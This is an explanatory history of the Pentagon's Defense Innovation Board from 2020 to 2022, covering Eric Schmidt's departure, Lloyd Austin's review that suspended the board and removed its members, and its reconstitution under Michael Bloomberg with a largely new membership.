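# Suspension and reconstitution of the Defense Innovation Board, 2020 to 2022

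## What the board was and how Eric Schmidt's chairmanship ended

The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) was a panel of unpaid outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense on technology and innovation. Ash Carter, Secretary of Defense under President Obama, set it up in 2016 and appointed Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, as its chair. Schmidt left in September 2020. Four and a half months later, Lloyd Austin, President Biden's Secretary of Defense, ended the members' appointments and halted the board's work while the Pentagon reviewed its advisory committees. The board returned in 2022 with a new set of members, chaired by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

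Carter wanted advice on things that Silicon Valley companies knew well, such as rapid prototyping, cloud applications and the use of data in business decisions. The founding announcement, the Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), excluded military operations and strategy from the board's work and said that Carter and Schmidt would choose the members jointly. But under the Defense Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* of August 2016, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary could legally authorize an appointment, after department lawyers and the office that manages advisory committees had checked the list of candidates. By 2020 the department's Chief Management Officer also had that power.

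The board operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law that governs how US agencies set up panels of outside advisers, balance their membership, open them to the public and renew them. Each panel needs a charter that sets its task, size and membership rules, and the agency must renew the charter for the panel to continue. The DIB's first charter, the Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* (2016), was filed on 15 April 2016; the word "Advisory" soon dropped out of the name. The charter in force when Schmidt left, the Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2020), was filed on 15 April 2020. Both charters made the DIB a discretionary committee, which an agency creates by choice rather than because a statute requires it. The Pentagon could therefore close the board, although Congress could and did give it assignments.

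Each committee also has a sponsor, the Pentagon office responsible for it. The DIB's sponsor was first the Deputy Chief Management Officer and later the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The board's 2016 charter allowed for 15 members, one full-time staff member and about $600,000 a year in running costs. The 2020 charter raised these to 20 members, seven staff and $1.75 million.

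Members from outside government served as special government employees, a legal category for outside experts who work for the government part-time or temporarily and are subject to federal ethics law. The department covered their travel but did not pay them. The board could only advise the department, which was free to ignore its recommendations. Members debated and voted on these recommendations in public meetings, planned for four times a year. Subcommittees did much of the drafting, but the 2020 charter required them to bring all their advice to the full board for discussion at an open meeting announced in advance.

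The board's best-known result is a set of five ethical principles for military AI. It approved them in October 2019 after 15 months of work, according to GovCIO's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. The department adopted them almost in full. The board also studied how the Pentagon buys software, on orders from Congress. The resulting *DIB SWAP Study Report* ("Software Acquisition and Practices") treated speed as the most important measure of a software program.

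### The meeting of 15 September 2020

Schmidt last presided over a public meeting on 5 March 2020, in Austin, Texas. "We work for free as special government employees," he told the audience, according to the transcript attached to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020). The Department of Defense planned another meeting for 23 June but cancelled it because of the pandemic. The department's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) for that meeting still listed Schmidt as chair.

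The board next met on 15 September, over Microsoft Teams, with Mark Sirangelo as chair. Sirangelo had joined in 2018. He had run the space systems division of Sierra Nevada Corporation, an aerospace contractor, and was now at the University of Colorado. Under the 2020 charter, the department's appointing authorities chose the chair from among the existing members.

As chairman, Sirangelo signed the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for the September session. At the session, he thanked the outgoing members, especially Schmidt, and welcomed a new member, the Stanford biology professor Drew Endy. Schmidt then thanked the outgoing members too. Michael Kratsios, the acting Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office sponsored the board, joined later and praised the board's influence on the department, mentioning the AI principles in particular.

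The minutes do not identify the other people who were leaving, but press reports named them as Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; and Walter Isaacson, the biographer and former head of the Aspen Institute. Pahlka led the meeting's discussion of a paper on using remote work to recruit technical staff, which the board approved unanimously. Hoffman and Isaacson are not among the 13 voting members listed as present. This is weak evidence that they were absent, because the list also omits Kurt DelBene of Microsoft, who spoke twice.

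### The supposed four-year limit

FedScoop's *Eric Schmidt and other founding Defense Innovation Board members depart* gives the usual explanation for the departures: the four had served four years, "which is the term limit established by the board's charter." Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* also states that member terms last four years. Sirangelo himself seems to have announced that Schmidt and several others had ended their four-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Mark Sirangelo Succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2020), a summary of reporting by the trade publication Inside Defense.

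The charter does not limit membership to four years. Under the 2020 text, the department appointed members "for a term of service of one-to-four years, with annual renewals," and a member could serve two consecutive terms without special approval. Someone who started a four-year term in 2016 could therefore have stayed until 2024 on an ordinary second appointment, and longer if the appointing authorities agreed. The founding charter and the membership plan of August 2016 had the same rule.

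The chairmanship was a separate appointment with a shorter term than board membership. Under the 2020 charter, a chair served for one to two years, with annual renewal, and could not remain chair after their membership ended. There was no cap on repeat terms as chair. The department could therefore choose someone other than Schmidt at regular intervals, but this clause did not require him to give up the chair or leave the board.

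Three of the members who stayed, Milo Medin, Michael McQuade and Neil deGrasse Tyson, had joined at about the same time as those who left. The dates below come from the department's March 2016 statement, ExecutiveGov (2016), DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), and the attendance list for 9 January 2017 in the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017).

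| Member | Selection announced | Listed as voting member, January 2017 | September 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Schmidt | 2 March 2016 | Yes | Left |
| Reid Hoffman | June 2016 | No | Left |
| Walter Isaacson | June 2016 | No | Left |
| Jennifer Pahlka | 26 July 2016 | Yes | Left |
| Milo Medin | 26 July 2016 | Yes | Stayed |
| Michael McQuade | 26 July 2016 | Yes | Stayed |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | 26 July 2016 | Yes | Stayed |

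These are the dates the Pentagon announced its choices. An appointment took effect only after the new member finished the department's onboarding process, and the charters, membership plan and minutes do not give exact start dates. A "No" in the third column shows only that the person was absent from one meeting.

Medin, McQuade and Tyson were voting by 9 January 2017, so a full first term would have ended for each of them by 9 January 2021 at the latest. They may have stayed on past September 2020 because the department gave them second terms, as the charter allowed, or because their paperwork cleared a few weeks after Pahlka's and their first terms had not yet run out. The second explanation is somewhat plausible, since onboarding took up the summer of 2016 and the board first met only that October. But it would also have to hold for Adam Grant and Marne Levine, who were also on the July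 2016 list, were voting by January 2017, and were present in September 2020. Second terms seem the simpler explanation, though this is a guess without the appointment papers.

On either account, the terms of Schmidt and the other three had probably expired, but they had not reached the term limit. Either the department chose not to reappoint them after their first terms or they chose not to continue, and none of the reports makes clear which.

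Little evidence points to a reason other than expired terms. *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board* (Doubleday, 2020) uses the phrase "has stepped down," which could suggest a resignation, but ExecutiveGov took its account of completed terms from the same Inside Defense coverage. Critics had objected to Schmidt's private investments while he advised the Pentagon, but FedScoop, Nextgov and ExecutiveGov did not connect his departure with those investments. The timing fits expiry reasonably well because four years before the meeting was September 2016, shortly before the board began its work, and three of the four who left were among the first people Carter had named. The handover was also friendly. Schmidt attended as a voting member under the new chair, and FedScoop quoted Kratsios praising him by noting how hard it is for a new organization to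 become influential.

Not reappointing someone can be a polite way to remove them, and it leaves little evidence. This is possible in Schmidt's case, but only as it is for anyone whose term ends. Leaving in 2020 also did not permanently bar anyone from returning, since Hoffman rejoined the board under Bloomberg.

### The work under way

Sirangelo took over three unfinished projects. The most substantial was a paper on how to test AI systems before the military relies on them, a process the Pentagon calls test, evaluation, verification and validation. The board had planned to debate a recommendation at the canceled June meeting. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) again lists a debate and a vote, this time for the September session.

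In September, the discussion was still about defining the problem. Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineering professor and former Navy pilot, used Tesla's self-driving technology to illustrate the weaknesses of AI-enabled systems. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, proposed sorting uncertainty by whether it arises in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the function that connects them. McQuade, who led the science and technology subcommittee, closed by saying that work would continue for a few months in the hope of presenting a paper at the next public meeting. Nextgov gave a more specific target of two reports by December, one with background and one with recommendations.

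It is unclear whether the board voted on anything related to AI testing that day. Nextgov and FedScoop both reported that it adopted a resolution, which according to Nextgov urged the department to develop its own testing methods quickly instead of waiting for outside solutions. The only vote in the minutes is the one on remote work, but the minutes are a three-page summary and may have left the resolution out. In any case, a resolution of that kind was a statement of intent, and the recommendations were still to come.

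They seem never to have arrived. The board apparently held no further public meeting before Austin's order. In October 2022, Reilly (2022) wrote in *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon* that the board was about to meet for the first time in two years. That fits a last meeting in September 2020, although "two years" is loose enough to cover a session that December as well. The AI testing paper is also absent from *Defense Innovation Board Products*, a list kept by the DIB's successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. But the list omits the AI ethics principles too, so the paper's absence is weak evidence. The apparent lack of a meeting is stronger evidence, because the board could not properly adopt the paper without one.

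The second project did reach Congress. The defense act for fiscal year 2020 required the Pentagon to set up training and certification for the people who write and buy its software. Section 862 of the act also required the DIB to assess progress in an initial report and a final report due a year after the law passed, a narrower job than judging software reform as a whole. The board approved its first assessment at the Austin meeting in March 2020 and committed in it to another in December (Defense Innovation Board, 2020).

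The second assessment was attached to the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Software Acquisition Training and Management Programs* (2021), which was dated January 2021 and was slightly late. The reviewers found the department's plans well aligned with the board's software study and asked the department to add a searchable database of software talent, more apprenticeships, and continuing education like that required of lawyers and doctors.

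The second assessment carries the board's name, but the review and conclusions are those of the science and technology subcommittee. It opens with only the subcommittee's review, whereas the first assessment opened by referring to the public meeting at which the full board would discuss it. Under the 2020 charter, subcommittees could not make recommendations on the board's behalf or report directly to the department. The September notice had listed a section 862 assessment for a vote, but the minutes describe only an overview of the task due in December, and the members could hardly have approved a review of a final report that the department had not yet finished. Unless the full board met without leaving a public record, the assessment probably never received the open discussion that the charter called for.

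The third project was the space subcommittee. In a memo of 4 April 2020 obtained by SpaceNews, David Norquist, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered that a Space Advisory Committee be set up under the DIB by the end of that month, with Sirangelo as its chair. Its job was to give the Pentagon's leaders outside advice on space technology and strategy while the new Space Force took shape. The charter filed eleven days later still listed only two permanent subcommittees, one for science and technology and one for workforce and culture. For the space group, the planned agenda for the September meeting listed only an update on its "administrative status and mandate," and Sirangelo did not name its members there. FedScoop and Nextgov nevertheless treated the subcommittee as a product of that meeting. It appears to have published nothing before Austin's order ended Sirangelo's chairmanship as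 well.

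## The 2021 order that emptied and halted the board

Changes to other Pentagon boards led to the order that ended Sirangelo's chairmanship. President Trump fired Secretary of Defense Mark Esper after losing the November 2020 election. Over the next two months the acting Secretary, Christopher Miller, removed dozens of outside advisers and replaced many of them with Trump loyalists.

### Miller's replacements

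The Defense Policy Board lost its best-known members first, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright, according to *DOD names new Defense Policy Board members in latest lame-duck shake up* (Bertuca, 2020). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021) put the number of removals at eleven when publicizing her letter praising Austin's later order. In December, Miller chose Michael Pillsbury of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as chair and picked nine more members. They included Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and Scott O'Grady, a retired Air Force captain who, Bertuca noted, had called for Trump to declare martial law to overturn the election.

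Miller next replaced members of the Defense Business Board, which advises on management. In early December, he named eleven new members, including the former Trump campaign officials Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, and thanked nine outgoing ones. The Department of Defense's *Statement on New Appointments to the Defense Business Board* describes the nine as people "serving in expired positions or whose tenures were terminated." According to an editor's note, the department revised the statement to describe the end of their service more accurately. Michael Bayer, the ousted chairman, told Inside Defense that his two-year term ran until late 2021. A congressional staffer called the shake-up "allowable, but not great." Steve Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had kept his seat, resigned in protest on 7 December.

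Miller made smaller changes to other boards. He chose two people for the Defense Science Board (Nelson, 2020, *DoD to Appoint Tidal McCoy, Jeff DeWit as Defense Science Board Members*) and two for subcommittees of the Defense Health Board (Department of Defense, 2020, *Statement on New Appointments to the Defense Health Board*). On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the Trump administration, the department swore in O'Grady and two others as members of the Defense Policy Board. The Biden administration then delayed seating several of Miller's other choices.

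Miller does not seem to have named anyone to the DIB. Associated Press' *Pentagon restarts 16 advisory boards after 7-month pause* (2021) lists the policy, health, science and business boards as the ones he changed. The main contrary evidence is Blank's (2020) comment, published with his resignation letter, that the administration had spent the past year replacing members of "every defense advisory board" with party loyalists. He counted innovation among the Pentagon's boards but named nobody who had joined or left the DIB. The known changes to the DIB came in September, two months before Miller took over.

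The announcements for the other four boards name 26 people, but the Associated Press counted more than 30 of Miller's late replacements among the members Austin dismissed. One of the unnamed replacements could have been a DIB member, though it would be odd for the department to announce its other choices and not that one.

### What Austin ordered

On 30 January 2021, eight days after the Senate confirmed him, Austin ordered a "zero-based review" in the Department of Defense memo *DoD Advisory Committees*. The review required every committee to justify its existence afresh.

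Austin immediately suspended all committee operations until the review ended, unless he or his deputy made an exception. This stopped the DIB's AI testing work and its space subcommittee. He also barred the interim Director of Administration and Management, who exercised the Secretary's powers under FACA, from creating or renewing any committee without permission from him or the deputy. A FACA charter normally lapses after two years, and the DIB's dated from April 2020, so a long enough freeze on renewals would have left the board without a charter.

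Austin next set a deadline of 16 February for the "conclusion of service" of every member whom he or another Pentagon official had the authority to appoint. Sponsors had until 26 February to send each of them a letter of thanks, using a text that the interim Director supplied. Two officials briefed reporters anonymously on 2 February, before the department had notified the boards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin Slashes Hundreds of Volunteer Advisory Positions*.

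The department gave conflicting accounts of how the members' service ended. Garamone's *Secretary of Defense Austin Directs ‘Zero-Based Review’ of DOD Advisory Committees*, published by the department's own news service, reported that Austin had directed the members to resign. Susan Gough, a Pentagon spokesperson, corrected this: "We did not ask for resignations, nor did we terminate the members." She said the department had "concluded their service." Either way, DIB members had lost their seats by 16 February.

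For the review, each sponsor had to write a business case, with evidence, for keeping each committee it oversaw. Austin asked the sponsors to compare each committee's work with the National Defense Strategy, the department's main statement of its priorities. He also asked them to consider merging committees into "a single cross-functional advisory committee" and to suggest changes in the law for committees required by statute.

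Thomas Muir, the interim Director of Administration and Management, and Beth George, the acting General Counsel, then had to make recommendations based on the business cases by 1 June. They could advise Austin to keep, merge, change or close a committee, and he would decide.

Austin also ordered a search for committees missing from his list of 42. Each part of the department had to certify by 28 February that it had no others. One committee not on the list, the Board of Advisors for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was later among those he cleared to resume.

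The last part of the memo set rules for appointing successors to the previous administration's choices, whom Austin was removing. Only Austin or his deputy could now approve an appointment, though in 2020 the Chief Management Officer could also approve appointments to the DIB. Sponsors had to develop their lists of candidates with the Secretary's special assistant for White House liaison. Candidates also had to fit the committee's membership balance plan, and nobody could start work before the department had completed their appointment.

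### Why the DIB lost its members

The memo lists the DIB as a discretionary board whose members the Secretary appoints. The board's sponsor had to submit its business case by 12 March, while most committees had until 30 April.

The entry does not mention the DIB's performance or any recent appointment to it. Austin judged almost everyone on the list by whether the Pentagon had appointed them. An official at the 2 February briefing defended ending all the terms at once as "equitable, fair, and uniformly consistent." The DIB therefore lost its members on the same day as the boards Miller had remade, although he had left it alone.

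The same test determined who stayed. The President and Congress choose the members of the boards of visitors at the Military, Naval and Air Force academies, and Austin had no power to remove them. Those boards still had to undergo the review. At the Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation, an Army school whose board has several appointing authorities, only the Secretary's appointees had to leave.

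Members could be removed even from committees required by law. For example, a statute required the Advisory Committee on Arlington National Cemetery, but its members lost their seats because the Secretary had appointed them.

Austin retained the members of two boards of actuaries, even though his memo lists the Secretary as their appointing authority. Air & Space Forces Magazine put them among the boards whose members the Secretary could not appoint or remove, which seems to conflict with the memo's list. Perhaps the law limits the grounds for removing these actuaries, but Austin gave no reason in the memo.

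Of the 42 boards, the Associated Press counted 31 that lost members and six that kept them. The other five had no members or had finished their work. The boards had more than 600 members in total, but the department did not track how many lost their seats and would say only "several hundred."

### A review that ran late

Political appointees normally fill the 12 sponsoring positions, but early in the review few of the new administration's appointees were in place, and only two had taken office by 22 February. Terence Emmert, the acting Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, was responsible for the DIB's business case. Gough argued that most of the acting officials had been in the department for some time and knew the committees' work.

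The department did not plan to consult former board members for the review. "Former board members are private citizens," Gough told Air & Space Forces Magazine, and sponsors should not be talking to them in an official capacity. This deprived the reviewers of an obvious source of information about which boards had been useful, though it may have been simpler legally.

The target of 1 June passed without public decisions. On 2 September, Pentagon press secretary John Kirby announced that the reviewers had finished and that Austin had cleared 16 committees to resume, as MeriTalk reported. A few days later, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said she hoped all the boards would be running by the end of the year. Austin cleared eight more on 24 September, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Austin Approves More DoD Advisory Committees for Resumption* (2021). By 6 December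 the total had reached 27, but the DIB was not among them.

The delay stands out because the DIB's business case was among the first due. The table shows the seven boards with the earliest deadlines.

| Board | Business case due | Cleared to resume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Policy Board | 16 February 2021 | 2 September 2021 |
| Defense Business Board | 16 February 2021 | 2 September 2021 |
| Advisory Committee on Arlington National Cemetery | 26 February 2021 | 24 September 2021 |
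| Reserve Forces Policy Board | 26 February 2021 | By 6 December 2021 |
| Defense Health Board | 12 March 2021 | 2 September 2021 |
| Defense Science Board | 12 March 2021 | 2 September 2021 |
| Defense Innovation Board | 12 March 2021 | 9 February 2022 |

The Defense Business Board was meeting again by 3 November 2021. The DIB did not get permission to restart until February 2022, when Austin cleared it and eight other committees and nominated Michael Bloomberg as DIB chair. Associated Press' *Bloomberg nominated to defense advisory board on innovation* (2022) and Inside Defense's *Austin taps Bloomberg to chair Defense Innovation Board* date the announcement to 9 February. The department's own news story, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *Former NYC Mayor Tapped to Lead Defense Innovation Board* (2022), is dated 10 February and gives a new total of 36 committees.

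None of these announcements explains the delay. *DOD Announces Chair for the Defense Innovation Board* notes only that Bloomberg would be the board's first chair since the review ended. The delay is most puzzling in comparison with the Defense Science Board, which had the same sponsor and deadline but came back five months earlier.

The department may have considered merging the two boards. Both advised on technology, and officials had told reporters in February 2021 that they wanted to address overlap between the boards' studies. The department had also set up an internal innovation steering group under the same Under Secretary who sponsored the DIB. Hicks described the group as unlike anything the department had before, according to Federal News Network's *DoD bringing back advisory groups, excited about innovation steering group potential*. With that group at work, an outside board on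 innovation may have seemed less urgent. But there is no direct evidence that either consideration delayed the DIB's return.

A simpler explanation, which seems somewhat more likely than the others, is that Austin wanted to have a chair ready. The department announced Bloomberg together with the board's return, while Kirby said positions on the other boards would be filled in the coming weeks. Still, eight more committees had waited just as long with no prominent chair to announce, so a slow process may just have delayed the DIB too.

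### Management review or removal of political appointees

In his memo, Austin presented the order as good stewardship, writing that the department had to keep checking whether each committee was still useful. He did not mention Miller or the recent appointments. The Washington Examiner's *Austin makes more moves to put his stamp on the Pentagon* (2021) described the order as a response to a "ham-fisted attempt" to install Trump loyalists.

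The department's own officials largely agreed with the second account of what prompted the order. When a reporter asked on 2 February whether the review was a reaction to the dismissals and appointments of the previous administration's final days, Kirby answered that the "frenetic activity" between November and January had "certainly helped drive him [Austin] to this decision," according to the transcript published with Garamone's *Austin Orders Military Stand Down to Address Challenge of Extremism* (2021). Gough said recent nominations had affected half the membership of both the policy and business boards.

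The review could still have been serious. Sponsors had to write business cases even for committees that had no members, and the list included intelligence boards exempt from FACA. But Austin closed hardly any boards. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gough said in December 2021 that the department had not dissolved any. After the February announcement, only three were still under review. The few committees that dropped off the list did so for other reasons. For example, one had finished its mission, and another moved to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Austin may have changed the missions or sizes of some of the remaining boards.

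It is also hard to see why a review required removing the members, since six boards went through the same process with all their members in place. The wish to remove Miller's appointees explains the choice better than the points a defender of the order could reasonably make, which are that an empty board is easier to merge or shrink and that suspended boards had no work for members to do.

Austin could presumably have dismissed only those appointees, using the same authority Miller had used to make room for them. But choosing whom to remove by who had appointed them would have looked like a repeat of what Miller had done. Removing everyone avoided this problem, but several hundred people lost their positions, most of whom had nothing to do with Miller's changes. The DIB seems to have been a particularly clear example, since it lost all its members and a year of work even though it had no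 known Miller appointees.

### What outsiders wanted from the review

Just before Austin's order became public, Blank, Raj Shah and Joe Felter wrote an article urging the new administration to remove the political appointees and rethink the boards' purpose. When Blank republished it, he added that Austin had fired everyone, not just the recent arrivals.

In *Pentagon Advisory Boards Need to Offer 10X Ideas, Not 10% Ones*, Blank, Shah and Felter (2021) argued that the Pentagon was mostly asking its boards for small improvements. They wrote that this works for an organization that is comfortably ahead, because people who know the existing systems well can suggest refinements. But new military technology now came largely from commercial companies, many of them Chinese, and the Pentagon could no longer predict or control it. They wanted the department to get incremental advice from consulting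 firms and ask the boards for much larger changes, such as new ways to choose technologies or recruit technical staff.

They also proposed a formula for membership:

- One third would be Pentagon insiders who knew how to get unusual ideas through the bureaucracy.
- One sixth would be insiders with a record of rebellious thinking, nominated by senior and mid-level managers.
- One third would be outside innovators with new technical insights from the past two years.
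- One sixth would be well-known outsiders who could give the board political cover and connections to large institutions.

Half of each board would therefore come from inside the department, which would have made the DIB a very different kind of board. The formula is hard to reconcile with the article's own definition of an advisory board as a group of outsiders who can give independent advice. Insiders would probably make a board's recommendations easier to carry out, but they might also be less willing to criticize their superiors.

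By the article's account, the DIB also needed this treatment least. Blank and colleagues named its software study as an exception to the usual small improvements and compared the board favorably with influential Cold War advisory panels. They mainly criticized other boards, which they thought had become resting places for political operatives.

*Reimagining Defense Advisory Boards* (Weinbaum, Myers and Shelton, 2022), a study from the nonprofit research institute RAND, takes a more administrative view. It draws on interviews with 16 current and former department officials about what had worked on past boards, a small sample that reflects the views of people who received advice more than those of people who gave it. RAND published the study on 9 February 2022, the day the department announced the DIB's return, too late for the published version to affect that decision. Officials may have seen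 earlier drafts, since the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work.

Weinbaum and colleagues emphasized the importance of the chair, who sets a board's culture. They recommended chairs who would listen to people at every level of the department and were good at building rapport within a varied group. For members, they suggested a more repeatable recruitment process, possibly with a public website where people could nominate themselves. They also wanted membership balance plans to address gender and groups historically excluded from national security decision-making. Like Blank, they believed a board needed a senior leader who cared about its work. They thought the best projects addressed a specific problem that mattered to the Secretary and that the department could not solve alone.

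Their most relevant proposal for the DIB was a formal way to pause a board when the Secretary or its sponsor did not want to use it. Leaders could then turn boards "on and off" instead of leaving them to advise someone uninterested. Austin had improvised something similar in 2021, but because he also removed the members, restarting the DIB meant recruiting new ones. In early 2025, the Pentagon's advisory committees had to justify their existence for the second time in five years, according to Military Times' *DOD advisory committees must prove warrior ethos in new directive* (2025).

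## Michael Bloomberg's appointment and the new membership

When Austin cleared the DIB to resume in February 2022, the board had no members and its charter had about nine weeks left. The department had to install a chair, renew the charter and recruit enough people to hold a meeting, which took until 17 October.

### The nomination

Kirby announced Bloomberg's nomination at a briefing on 9 February. He said that Austin wanted to use Bloomberg's "experience in strategic insights on innovation, business, and public service," according to Defense One's *Mike Bloomberg Named Chair of Defense Innovation Board*.

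In its written announcement, the Department of Defense cited Bloomberg's record as a founder and mayor as the basis for choosing him. It credited him with leading New York's recovery after the September 11 attacks and making the city a center for technology. It also praised his company, Bloomberg L.P., for making the financial system more transparent, and his foundation for its use of data. The department did not mention any military or scientific experience. In his own statement, Bloomberg argued that the largest and most complex government agency also had to be the most forward-thinking.

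These are reasons for choosing a well-known manager. Carter had also picked a famous executive, Schmidt, but Schmidt's company worked directly on the cloud computing and AI that the board later studied. The department did not say that Bloomberg had the personal qualities RAND had recommended in a chair, but such qualities rarely appear in press releases.

Defense One described Bloomberg as replacing Sirangelo, although the chair had been vacant for almost a year. The charter required the department to choose a chair from existing members, and there were none, so Bloomberg had to become a member before he became chair or at the same time. This may be why the department called it a nomination rather than an appointment.

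Officials were still reviewing candidates for the other seats. Tim Gorman, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense One that Austin wanted experts who "represent the diversity of America," including executives, technologists, academics and researchers.

### Eight months from clearance to a meeting

The table divides the time between the board's last known public meeting under its old members and its first under Bloomberg.

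| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 September 2020 | Last known public meeting of the old board | |
| 30 January 2021 | Austin suspends the board | 137 |
| 9 February 2022 | Austin clears the board and nominates Bloomberg | 375 |
| 21 April 2022 | Notice of the charter renewal appears | 71 |
| 22 June 2022 | Austin swears in Bloomberg | 62 |
| 17 October 2022 | Department names seven members; the board meets | 117 |

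The gap after the Defense Innovation Board's September 2020 public meeting lasted 762 days, provided that the board held no public meeting in between. The board counted that meeting as its sixteenth public session in about four years. At that rate, it missed seven or eight meetings.

The suspension accounts for only about half of the gap. Another 250 days passed after Austin gave permission to restart, whereas the Defense Business Board was meeting again about two months after its clearance. Attributing the whole two-year gap to the review is therefore somewhat misleading, although the review did create the need to recruit an entirely new board.

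The board's charter came close to expiring. The department dated the renewal notice 15 April 2022, exactly two years after it filed the old charter, and published the notice six days later. In 2020, it had published its notice six days before filing the charter. The 2022 notice does not give a filing date for the new charter, so the old one may have lapsed for a few days, but the department called its action a renewal, which suggests that it filed in time. The approaching expiry may also help explain why Austin acted on the DIB in February, since without a decision by mid-April the department would have had to establish the board again.

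Austin swore in Bloomberg at the Pentagon on 22 June. In *Michael Bloomberg Sworn In as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2022), the Department of Defense said it looked forward to working with him and "all the esteemed members of the board," but it had not yet announced any other members. Neither this announcement nor the one in February explains why the oath came more than four months after the nomination. Some of that time probably went to the usual checks on a nominee's finances and outside interests, since Bloomberg's were unusually large.

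### What changed in the charter

The two renewal notices give the impression that the review gave the board a new mission. The April 2020 notice (Department of Defense, 2020) described the board's subject as "integrated change to organizational structure and process," together with business concepts and uses of technology. The later notice (Federal Register, 2022) instead tasked the board with helping the department "accelerate innovation adoption" in its culture, technologies, structures and processes.

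The 2022 notice described the Defense Innovation Board's task in words that were already in the full charter the board received in April 2020, nine months before Austin ordered the review. The 2020 notice had summarized the task in different words from the charter and left out the rules on terms, so those rules look new in 2022 when they were not. Comparing both notices with the 2020 charter shows that most of the apparent changes were not changes to the charter.

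| Subject | 2020 notice | 2020 charter | 2022 notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum size | 20 members | 20 members | 20 members |
| Main task | Advice on integrated change to structure, business concepts and technology | Advice on speeding up the adoption of innovation | Same as 2020 charter |
| Officials who can raise topics | Secretary, Deputy Secretary, Chief Management Officer, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Same four officials | Same, without the Chief Management Officer |
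| Qualifications | Business leadership, adoption of technology, development of technology, or academic distinction | Same four | Same four, plus a sentence on diversity |
| Length of service | Not given | One to four years, renewed annually; two consecutive terms without special approval | Same as 2020 charter |
| Chair | Not mentioned | Chosen from approved members for one to two years | One member serves as chair; length not given |
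| Employment status | Special government employees, or regular employees if already in federal service | Same | Same |
| Compensation | Travel costs only | Travel costs only | Travel costs only |

One real change is the removal of the Chief Management Officer. This probably had more to do with Congress abolishing that post in January 2021 than with the review.

Another addition is a sentence calling for members with "a diversity of background, experience, and thought." It fits Gorman's account of what Austin was looking for, and it is the addition most likely to have come from the new administration. It sets no quota and does not require any particular expertise. The department also added that the list of people who could raise topics applied unless a statute or presidential directive provided otherwise. This seems to have little practical effect, since Congress had been giving the board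 assignments for years.

The board remained a discretionary committee under the same regulation, which both the 2020 charter and the 2022 notice cite. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also remained its sponsor, an arrangement the Department of Defense had made before the review by amending the board's 2018 charter. Colleen Laughlin stayed on as the board's senior staff member and opened both the September 2020 and October 2022 meetings, but everyone she had worked for on the board had left.

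The 2022 notice does not list the budget, staff numbers or permanent subcommittees, which the review may have changed. By early 2023, temporary task forces were doing the preparatory work that the two permanent subcommittees had done in 2020. The 2020 charter had already allowed this, provided that the sponsor or an appointing official set out each group's task in writing.

The published terms for the DIB show no merger or change of mission. The department could have renewed the same charter in 2022 without removing anyone.

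### Who left and who arrived

On 17 October 2022, the Department of Defense announced seven members to join Bloomberg on the board (*Secretary of Defense Welcomes Defense Innovation Board to the Pentagon*, 2022). The table compares these eight people with the 13 voting members listed in the September 2020 minutes. It classifies each person by their main career, which is a rough method for people who have had several.

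| Main background | September 2020 | October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, computing and engineering research | Missy Cummings, Danny Hillis, Richard Murray, Daniela Rus | None |
| Other natural and social science | Drew Endy, Adam Grant, Neil deGrasse Tyson | None |
| Leadership of research or engineering education | Michael McQuade | Gilda Barabino |
| Technology companies and investment | Marne Levine, Milo Medin, Eric Schmidt | Michael Bloomberg, Reid Hoffman |
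| Data and digital services | Jennifer Pahlka | Ryan Swann |
| Aerospace industry | Mark Sirangelo | None |
| Senior defense, intelligence or congressional posts | None | Susan Gordon, Michael Mullen, Will Roper, Mac Thornberry |

None of the 13 came back, though Hoffman had served on the old board until 2020.

Half of the new board had held high office in national security. Mullen, a retired admiral, had been Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Gordon had been the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Roper had run acquisition for the Air Force. The other newcomers were Barabino and Swann. Barabino was president of Olin College of Engineering and a former engineering dean at the City College of New York. Swann was chief data analytics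 officer at the investment company Vanguard and had worked on federal data policy.

The largest loss was in technical research. Rus directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Murray was a control engineer at the California Institute of Technology. With Cummings and Hillis, they had supplied most of the technical discussion of AI testing in September 2020. Murray had contrasted a fighter aircraft, which has physical limits, with the cyber domain, where the boundaries of a system are hard to identify. He was also leading a new project on digital engineering, the use of computer models to design and deliver weapons and other systems. McQuade was vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *Pentagon tech advisers to deliver recommendations on how the military can test* (Doubleday, 2020).

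Finishing the old board's paper on AI testing would have been much harder for the new members, and the department did not ask them to. They did have technical experience, since Hoffman had co-founded an AI company, Inflection AI, and Roper taught at Georgia Tech. They could also have interviewed outside specialists, as the old board had done for its AI testing work.

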